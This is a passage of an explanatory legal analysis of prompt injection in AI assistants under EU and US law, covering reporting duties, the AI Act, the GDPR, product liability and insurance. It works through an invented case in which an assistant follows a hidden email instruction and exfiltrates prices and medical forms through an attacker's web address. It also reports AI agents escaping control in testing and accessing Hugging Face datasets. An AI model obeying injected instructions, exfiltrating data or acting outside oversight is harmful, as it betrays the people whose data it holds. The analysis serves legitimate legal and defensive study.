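| Wednesday 3 March, 15:00 (24 hours) | An early warning, including the EU countries where it knows the product is available |
| Friday 5 March, 15:00 (72 hours) | A general description of the flaw and the attack, what the vendor has done and what users can do |
| Monday 22 March (14 days after the block) | A final report on the severity and impact, any information about the attacker, and the remedy |

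The vendor files these reports on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reports go to ENISA and to a national incident response team, which normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. The vendor must also tell affected users about the flaw and anything they can do to protect themselves. If it doesn't tell them in time, the national team may do so instead.

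These reporting rules set no deadline for a repair, because the 14 days for the final report start when any corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. Blocking the attack route probably counts as such a measure, even if the provider needs months to train a more resistant model. If the vendor finds no remedy, the final report is never due, though the national team can ask for an intermediate one.

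A vendor that breaks the reporting rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The rules cover older products, including ones the vendor no longer supports. But vendors do not have to report exploitation they knew about before 11 September 2026, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

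### What "actively exploited" means for prompt injection

Under the Act, a flaw is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Schutzwerk reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, does not consider a published attack enough if nobody has observed its use. The websites Zscaler found, which contained hidden requests for payments from agents, would presumably not be enough either unless a vendor had evidence that its own product had acted on them.

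Deciding what counts as the flaw is harder. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which could describe an assistant's general tendency to follow instructions in its data. On that reading, a vendor might report the tendency once and treat every later theft as another exploitation of the same flaw. A vendor that knew of one attack before September 2026 might even argue that it never has to report the tendency.

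At the other extreme, each new wording could count as a separate flaw, and the vendor would have to file a report whenever an attacker stole something with a reworded email.

It is more useful to define a flaw by its path through the product, including where the text enters, what data it can reach and how the data leaves. Two emails that use the same image link would exploit one flaw, but a theft through a Jira connector would exploit another. The vendor can change each of these paths, and customers can often do something about them. The Commission could add such an example to its guidance.

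Shared models raise a similar problem, because a manufacturer has to report an exploited flaw in another company's component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. If criminals use a model's weakness to steal data from one assistant, vendors of other assistants built on that model don't have to report it until attackers exploit it in their products too.

The evidence requirement also gives vendors an incentive to keep fewer logs. A vendor with detailed logs will discover thefts and have to report them, while one with few logs may never reach a reasonable degree of certainty that a theft occurred. This is a particular problem for zero-click attacks like EchoLeak.

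### Security requirements from December 2027

From 11 December 2027, the Act will require manufacturers to assess their products' security risks, ship them with secure default settings and test them regularly. They will also have to have a coordinated disclosure policy and handle flaws for as long as they expect people to use the product, normally at least five years. More than a third of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no reporting channel, so requiring a disclosure policy could considerably change practice among vendors the Act covers.

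Annex I of the Act also requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Manufacturers apply this requirement on the basis of a risk assessment, so it can be read as a duty to close the harmful paths a vendor knows about, such as the one through Teams in EchoLeak. A literal reading is less workable because it could ban almost any assistant that reads strangers' text.

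Under the guidance, vendors cannot simply accept whatever risk remains. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that if the available measures cannot adequately address a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. David C similarly advises that some tasks may not suit a language model. Schutzwerk adds that a manufacturer cannot pass an unresolved design problem to customers with a vague disclaimer, so telling them to use a product only on trusted networks does not replace a login. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose agent accepts text from anyone could not rely on a warning that the agent is vulnerable to prompt injection.

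Updates may also create new duties. If a change affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose, the Act treats the result as a new product, and the affected parts need a new assessment. Adding a connector through which data could leak, or switching to a model less resistant to attack, could have this effect.

A vendor that builds on a free library, such as those for the Model Context Protocol, remains responsible for its whole product. It must check the library with due care, report flaws to the maintainers unless they already know, and share any fix it writes. These duties support Anthropic's position that developers must check the commands their products pass to the protocol, but they do not settle whether Anthropic should have chosen a safer default.

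### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate security duties for high-risk systems and for the most powerful models. High-risk uses include screening job applications and assessing people's credit. A general office assistant is usually not high-risk, but a commercial version of the hiring system that Roy and colleagues built would be.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit flaws to change how the system behaves. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Instructions hidden in a CV fit this description, although the article does not name prompt injection. The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

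Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their providers must test them with attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure. In 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for these models:

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
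|---|---|---|
| Article 15, for listed uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 55, for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 since August 2026. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a provider should divide responsibility for systemic risk among its staff, including who owns a risk and who checks the work.

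Article 55 would do little about a theft of data from one office assistant. Its duty to protect the model mainly covers theft of the model or tampering with it. A "serious incident" means harm such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of fundamental rights, so the theft of a company's prices would probably not qualify.

If the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act both cover a high-risk product, the manufacturer can meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act and showing this in its declaration of conformity.

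### Personal data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to both hosted and installed assistants that handle personal data. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, given the state of the art and the cost, including regular testing where appropriate. This duty applies to both the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and any processor that handles it on the controller's behalf. With an office assistant, the employer is usually the controller and the vendor a processor.

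The standard depends on the state of the art, so it should become stricter as defences improve. It also depends on cost, so a vendor would find it harder to defend leaving open an unneeded route for data than deciding against CaMeL. Employers have duties too, and an employer that let every employee's assistant read the salary files would share the blame.

If the stolen prices in the invented case had been salaries, the vendor would have had to tell the employer without undue delay. The employer would then have had 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk was high, the employer would also have had to tell the employees. One email could therefore trigger two reporting deadlines, which would apply to different companies and start at different times. Addleshaw Goddard reported in September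 2026 that the EU was still considering a single entry point for such reports.

### United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires vendors to secure AI products or report flaws in them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and has long used this power against companies with poor data security. A vendor that advertised strong protection against prompt injection because of results on an easy test could face FTC action, but usually only after customers had relied on the claim.

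Companies listed on US stock exchanges generally must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Hospitals and financial firms must follow their sectors' security and breach rules, which can cover an assistant that handles their data.

Every U.S. state requires companies to notify people about certain breaches of personal data. California and New York also require reasonable security for such data and generally give companies 30 days to notify the people affected. These laws cover listed kinds of information, such as social security numbers and bank details, so the theft of a confidential budget might not require notice.

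California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and secure unreleased models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will add a 72-hour reporting duty in January 2027. Both laws concern disasters and loss of control over a model, so neither would normally cover a prompt injection attack that steals a customer's emails.

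Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in federal testing before release. The testing would give the government more evidence about models, but the bill would not require an application vendor to tell customers about a flaw in a connector or a link filter.

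### Flaws that only a researcher has demonstrated

The Cyber Resilience Act's recitals exclude flaws found through good-faith testing from mandatory notification. If Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft today, and Microsoft found no sign of an attack, the Act would let Microsoft keep the flaw secret from authorities and customers while it worked on a fix.

The exemption avoids creating a central store of unrepaired flaws, but it leaves customers uninformed while they wait for a fix. Vendors and researchers may report flaws voluntarily, though ENISA's platform did not yet accept such reports in mid-October 2026.

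From December 2027, Annex I will require manufacturers to fix flaws without delay and to publish information about a fixed flaw once an update is available, whether or not anyone has exploited it. An eight-month delay like the one in fixing CoSnitch would then be hard to defend for a product the Act covers. The vendor of a web-only assistant would still have no such duty to publish.

The GDPR's rules on data breaches apply even when the person who gains access to personal data means no harm. If a researcher tests an assistant with invented data in their own accounts, no personal data leaks and there is no breach to report. But when Sumit Shah obtained other customers' delivery details from a chatbot, he gained unauthorised access to real people's data. Under the GDPR, a company in that position would have to assess the risk to those people and might have to notify the data protection authority.

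A private report of a flaw can matter legally even when the vendor has no duty to pass it on. Once a vendor knows that a stranger's email can extract personal data, it can no longer call that risk unforeseen. If it doesn't fix the flaw, a regulator could find its security inadequate under Article 32 of the GDPR even before any criminal uses the flaw.

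## Who pays when a flaw causes harm

Suppose a travel company in Vienna arranges holidays for people with chronic illnesses. In May 2027 it receives an email that looks like a hotel's enquiry but contains a hidden instruction. A sales clerk asks the company's AI assistant to summarise the day's mail. Following the hidden instruction, the assistant collects the company's negotiated hotel prices and the medical forms of 400 customers, and sends them to the attacker by opening a web address the attacker owns.

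Three companies could have done more to prevent this. The model provider had published tests in which about 3% of indirect injections succeeded. The application vendor launched the assistant in January 2027 with access to any web address, and did not change this when a researcher warned the company in February. The travel company, which is the deployer, kept the medical forms in a folder open to all staff, although only two employees needed them.

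A competitor gets hold of the prices and undercuts the company, which loses €300,000 of business. The company also spends €60,000 investigating the theft and notifying customers. Most customers suffer no loss they can measure in money, but one develops an anxiety disorder that costs her €4,000 in treatment and lost wages.

The attacker is legally responsible for all of this, but victims of data theft can rarely identify the thief, let alone collect money from them. Suing is more realistic when the suspect is a known company. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, filed suit in Massachusetts against its competitor Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had used prompt injection to extract the chatbot's system prompt. The Vienna company has no such suspect, so the loss has to fall on the victims or the companies that supplied and set up the assistant.

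### Which losses the EU's product rules cover

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, is the EU's main law on compensation for faulty products. It replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers liable even if they were not careless. The victim has to prove only that a product was defective and caused damage.

Under the Directive, software counts as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet. It therefore covers a chatbot that exists only on a website, while the Cyber Resilience Act usually does not. Companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. Free, open-source software supplied non-commercially is exempt, but a vendor that builds it into a commercial product is responsible for any defect in that software.

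Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for work

The travel company therefore gets nothing under the Directive for its lost business or the cost of its investigation. Most of the customers get nothing either. The attacker copied their medical data without destroying it. According to the Directive's recitals, a leak is different from destruction, and a privacy infringement does not by itself create liability. The customer with the anxiety disorder is the exception, because a diagnosed psychological illness counts as personal injury. She could claim her €4,000, plus an amount for her suffering if Austrian law allows it.

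If a hidden instruction made someone's personal AI assistant delete their family photos, they could claim the cost of recovering them, unless they had a free backup. If it made an agent pay a false invoice, even a consumer could not claim the lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also distinguishes harm to people from lost money, and reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by its AI agent.

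The Directive is therefore poorly suited to data theft, the harm researchers have demonstrated most often. It would matter more if an injection reached an assistant that controlled someone's heating or managed their medicines.

### Whether the assistant was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers the product's foreseeable uses, the other products it connects to, and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. According to the recitals, a security vulnerability can make a product defective.

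Reading email from strangers is a normal use of an office assistant, so the vendor cannot dismiss the case as misuse. A warning in the documentation about prompt injection would not be enough either, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

The vendor's best argument is that nobody can expect complete resistance to injection when no model offers it. The customer could not win just by pointing to a competitor that uses a safer design like CaMeL, because the existence of a safer product does not by itself prove a defect. She would do better to focus on the assistant's ability to send data out by opening arbitrary web addresses, which it does not need to do to summarise mail.

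A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence would probably fail for prompt injection, which researchers have written about since 2022. A vendor also cannot use it for a known problem that it does not know how to solve, because the defence covers only defects that nobody could have discovered. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national laws by the law firm Reed Smith, Finland excludes this defence.

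Manufacturers of traditional products are not liable for defects that arise after the product leaves their control. A software vendor that can still update its product loses this protection, including when the defect is a missing security update. The Directive does not require vendors to issue updates, but it makes them liable for covered damage that follows if they don't. A vendor of installed software can sometimes blame a victim who ignored an update, but the vendor of a hosted assistant installs the updates itself, so the three months between the researcher's warning and the theft would count against it.

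Which rules apply also depends on when the product reached the market. The old rules still apply to products that were on the market before 9 December 2026, and lawyers disagreed about whether those rules covered hosted software. A later change brings an older product under the new rules only if it is substantial. Unless product safety law sets its own test, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen in its risk assessment, and must create or increase a danger. Letting an assistant open web pages might qualify. Many current assistants were on sale before December 2026, so courts may have to decide which update, if any, brought each one under the new rules.

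### How a customer could prove it

The customer has never seen the vendor's code or logs. If she can show a court that her claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. She might ask for the record of what the assistant retrieved and opened, the researcher's report from February, and the vendor's test results. The vendor may have to compile these in a form she can understand. The court has to keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.

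The Directive also lets courts presume some facts in the claimant's favour, although the vendor can try to disprove them.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The vendor fails to disclose evidence it has to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | The product was defective |
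| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption is the most useful in cases about language models, because the claimant does not have to explain how the model works or why this makes proof difficult. She only has to show that a defect was likely. The presumption would probably help her less in proving that the leak caused her illness, because that depends on medical evidence and has little to do with the model's complexity.

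A product that lacks legally required logging also counts as breaking a safety rule. This partly offsets the incentive to keep few logs, but only where the law requires logging.

### How liability is shared in the EU

The language model is probably a component of the assistant. If the model was defective too, the customer could sue both the vendor and the model provider and recover the full amount from either.

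However, the provider would have a good defence, because the maker of a component is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. The provider had published the model's 3% failure rate, and the vendor then gave the model access to mail from strangers, private files and any web address.

Under the Directive, a third party's deliberate exploitation of a flaw does not reduce what the vendor owes the customer. The travel company's open folder probably does not reduce it either, since the company is also a third party in the customer's claim. A liability cap in the vendor's contract does not bind the customer. The vendor may be able to recover part of the money from others afterwards under national law.

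The travel company would count as a manufacturer if it had offered the assistant to its customers under its own name, even if another company had written all the software.

### Which countries have adopted the Directive

EU directives take effect through national laws, and the deadline for this directive is 9 December 2026. Around August, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Reed Smith also reported that the directive, which originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December, had been corrected to include that day.

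The Bundestag has since passed Germany's new product liability law, according to an October press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In Austria, the public consultation on a bill ended on 12 November, but the bill had not reached parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

The delay could affect the Vienna case. A person generally cannot rely on a directive alone when suing a private company. If Austria's law comes too late to cover an assistant launched in January 2027, the customer would have to rely on the older Austrian law. The courts must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows. She might also be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state for the delay.

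National laws may also differ. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts word the "excessive difficulties" test less strictly, which could make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumption. The Directive does not expressly allow this looser wording, so the courts may have to decide whether it is permitted.

### The AI Liability Directive

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the travel company itself. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make suing over AI systems easier under each country's ordinary rules on fault. Companies as well as people could have used it, for any type of damage that national law covers. In some cases, courts could have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused an AI system's harmful output, and ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. An office assistant is usually not high-risk, so the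 travel company would have gained less than a job applicant rejected by a hiring system.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. When the European Parliament debated AI on 22 October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed the "big reluctance" of national governments and pointed to the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

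The debate divided the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which were not yet in force. The split did not strictly follow party lines, as the German conservative Axel Voss wanted liability requirements to be part of an international inspection scheme.

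The Socialist Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, has made the best argument for a new law. He argues that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims, and that victims still have trouble proving fault and causation. Both points apply to the travel company. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which everyone holds the manufacturer liable. This comparison is less helpful here, because the Product Liability Directive already covers the damage an exploding charger does to people and property, but not losses such as stolen prices.

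Reviving the old proposal would fill only part of that gap. It would have made fault easier to prove, but it would not have created a right to compensation for lost business where national law has none. It also might not have overridden the cap in the vendor's contract.

The renewed interest came mainly from incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organisations during testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, said in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that these incidents had led several members of Parliament to see gaps in the law. A law written for such incidents, like the one Van Sparrentak wants on the testing and development of AI, would not necessarily help victims of prompt injection.

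### Compensation under the GDPR

The GDPR fits the customers' losses much better. Anyone who suffers damage because a company broke the regulation can claim compensation, including for distress. The travel company is the controller of the medical data and the vendor is its processor. The GDPR gives health data extra protection, so the company would find it difficult to defend the open folder.

In December 2023, in a case about hacked Bulgarian tax records, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a well-founded fear of data misuse can count as damage, and that the data controller must prove its security was appropriate. A successful attack does not by itself show that the security was inadequate, but the controller can still be liable even though someone else committed the crime.

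The customers could also sue the vendor, which has its own duty under the GDPR to keep the data secure. If both companies are responsible, the customers can claim the full amount from either one, and the company that pays can recover the other's share. If the model provider handled the data as a subprocessor and failed in its duties, the vendor is responsible to the travel company for that failure.

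The compensation may be small. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about €100 could be appropriate for people who had merely lost control of data that strangers collected from Facebook. At that rate, the 400 customers would receive €40,000 in total. A court might award more for medical details, which are more sensitive than most of the Facebook data, and an Austrian court would not have to follow the German figure. Few people would go to court over €100, but consumer organisations can bring some claims on behalf of a group.

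The hotel prices are not personal data, so the GDPR gives the travel company no compensation for losing them. The company can try to recover its own losses from the vendor under their contract. If it pays €50,000 a year for the assistant and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, that limit is €50,000.

| Loss | Product Liability Directive | GDPR | Contract with the vendor |
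|---|---|---|---|
| €300,000 of lost business | No | No | Perhaps, within the €50,000 limit |
| €60,000 for investigating and notifying | No | No | Probably, within the same limit |
| Distress of 400 customers | No | Yes, from either company if it broke the rules | Customers have no contract with the vendor |
| €4,000 for one customer's illness | Yes, if a defect caused it | Yes, if a breach of the rules caused it | Customers have no contract with the vendor |

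The company therefore bears at least €310,000 of its own €360,000 loss, even if the vendor was mostly to blame.

### The same leak under US law

If the company were in California, it would also start with its contract. Software contracts between businesses often exclude lost profits and cap total liability. Such an exclusion would remove the $300,000 claim for lost business, and the cap would limit recovery of the remaining $60,000 in costs to $50,000. US courts usually enforce these terms between companies, but many will not let a vendor limit its liability for gross negligence, an extreme form of carelessness.

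A dispute over ordinary software shows how much money can depend on the gross negligence exception to a liability cap. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at Delta Air Lines, which cancelled thousands of flights. Delta claims about $500 million in losses, while CrowdStrike argues that their contract limits its liability to less than $10 million. In 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence. Delta argued that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tested the update on a single computer. A language model vendor that ignored a researcher's working demonstration of a vulnerability for three months might face a similar argument.

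The travel company might try to avoid the contract by suing for ordinary negligence, but most states have an economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses. One reason for the rule is that companies can divide such risks in their contracts, and another is that a single mistake could otherwise create almost unlimited liability. The first reason is weaker for a small company that had to accept the vendor's standard terms.

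The customers have no contract with the vendor, but some courts have let people in their position sue. In 2018, Pennsylvania's highest court let employees of a hospital group sue their employer for negligence after criminals stole their data, even though their losses were financial. Other states are stricter. In federal court, people who seek damages must also show a concrete harm. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, the risk of future misuse alone has not been enough. A customer whose only harm is worry might therefore have a stronger claim in Vienna than in San Francisco.

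Like the EU Directive, US product liability law mainly compensates for injury and property damage. Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app after her son's death. That decision could help the customer with the anxiety disorder, but it would do little for the travel company.

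The customers have a more direct claim under California's privacy law. If a business's poor security allows someone to steal certain unencrypted personal data, including medical information, each person affected can claim $107 to $799 (the 2026 range) without proving a financial loss. For 400 customers, the total would be about $43,000 to $320,000. The claim would be against the travel company, because it collected the data, and the law applies only to businesses above a certain size.

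States can sue over false security claims under their own consumer-protection laws, much as the FTC can under federal law. If the vendor had made such a claim, the travel company might also recover some of its fees. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a state lawsuit, filed in June, that combines several of these theories. Its ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance.

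Courts have held deployers responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about refunds. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, so the case does not show how a court would divide the blame for a prompt injection.

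### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

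OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a weak answer on foreseeability, because if every major lab knows about a danger, OpenAI can hardly say that it could not have expected it.

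The facts differ greatly from those in the Vienna case. OpenAI had built the models, removed some of their safeguards for testing and run the test environment, so there was no separate application vendor or deployer to share the blame. The agents were not following a stranger's hidden instruction. Hugging Face was an outsider that had not chosen to use the agents, while the travel company had chosen its assistant and decided which files it could read.

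The remedies also differ. California wants court orders, the surrender of profits, the return of any money OpenAI obtained improperly, and a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The penalties would go to public funds, so they would not compensate Hugging Face or the dataset owners.

A ruling for California could still help victims of prompt injection. Their lawyers could argue that a theft is foreseeable when a vendor knows that models sometimes follow instructions from outsiders, yet gives a model access to private files and a way to send data out. But the ruling would probably not settle how to divide the loss when the customer's settings made it worse.

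Four non-profits filed a broader lawsuit against five AI companies a few days earlier. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for an injunction rather than damages, so victims would not receive money from this case either.

### What insurance pays for

Cyber insurance usually covers the cost of investigating a theft and notifying customers, and often the cost of customers' lawsuits. In the Vienna case, it might cover the €60,000 and the GDPR claims. Policies commonly exclude the value of stolen trade secrets, so the company would probably bear the €300,000 of lost business itself.

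The vendor would look to errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from liability policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for many US insurers, has offered them exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for errors and omissions policies and some others, which applies to almost any use of AI. These exclusions apply only if an insurer adds them to a policy, so a buyer has to check the vendor's policy.

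An insurance exclusion matters most when the vendor is small. Januschewsky, the Austrian writer, is about to release an app he built himself with Claude Code, and argues that product liability will affect small software makers more than the AI Act will. If an uninsured one-person company owed €360,000, the victim might win in court and still not be paid. The Commission must report by December 2030 on how the Product Liability Directive is working, including whether manufacturers can get insurance.

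### Who should bear the loss

One way to decide who should pay is to ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, a test that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The idea is that whoever has to pay for a loss has a reason to prevent it, so the law should make the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost pay.

Suppose the vendor has 2,000 customers like the travel company, and that each year one in 200 suffers a theft like this one. That is ten thefts a year. Each costs €364,000, leaving aside the customers' distress, so the total is €3.64 million. The costs of prevention might look like this:

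| Who acts | What they do | Cost | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Stops the assistant from opening unapproved addresses | €1 million in total | Thefts of both prices and medical forms by this route |
| Deployers | Restrict the folder of medical forms | €200 each, or €400,000 in total | Thefts of the forms by most routes, but not of the prices |
| Model provider | Trains a more resistant model | Several million euros | Some attacks on every product that uses the model |

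These figures are invented, but the differences between the steps are realistic. The vendor can close the exit once for all deployers, while each deployer has to check its own folders.

The argument for making the vendor pay is that it designed the exit, received the researcher's warning and could act on it, while the travel company did not know the exit existed. Liability would also restore the incentive to fix flaws, which caps weaken. With a cap of €50,000 per customer, ten thefts cost the vendor at most €500,000 a year in contract claims, less than the €1 million it would spend on closing the exit. If it had to pay the full €3.64 million, closing the exit would be worthwhile.

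The main objection to making the vendor always pay is that deployers might become careless. The vendor cannot see which customers leave medical forms open to all staff, so it would have to charge careful customers more to cover the losses of careless ones.

The argument for making the deployer pay starts from this difference in knowledge. The travel company knew which files were sensitive, decided what the assistant could read and profited from using it. Its customers had also entrusted their data to the company, not the vendor. The argument is convincing for the medical forms, since restricting the folder would have cost €200 and also protected the forms from curious employees. It fails for the hotel prices, because the sales clerk needed them for ordinary work and the company could have protected them only by making the assistant much less useful.

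Making both companies pay protects the customers best. They can claim the full amount from whichever company is easier to sue, without first finding out whether the folder or the exit contributed more to the harm. The GDPR already works this way when both companies have broken its rules. But the companies then have to divide the bill, and arguing over logs and settings could cost more than the customers' €40,000. They could avoid this by agreeing on fixed shares in advance.

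By the test of cheapest prevention, the vendor should bear most of the €300,000 in lost business, because only it could have protected the prices at a reasonable cost. The two companies should share the customers' claims, since each could have protected the medical forms cheaply. Current law comes closer to this result for the customers than for the travel company, which bears most of its own loss because of the cap.

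The case against the model provider is weaker, because retraining costs the most and stops only some attacks, and the provider could not know that this vendor would leave open a route out of its system. The provider should still share the loss if it gave the vendor misleading test results or replaced the model with one less resistant to attack without saying so, because the vendor then lacked the information it needed to decide how much protection to build.
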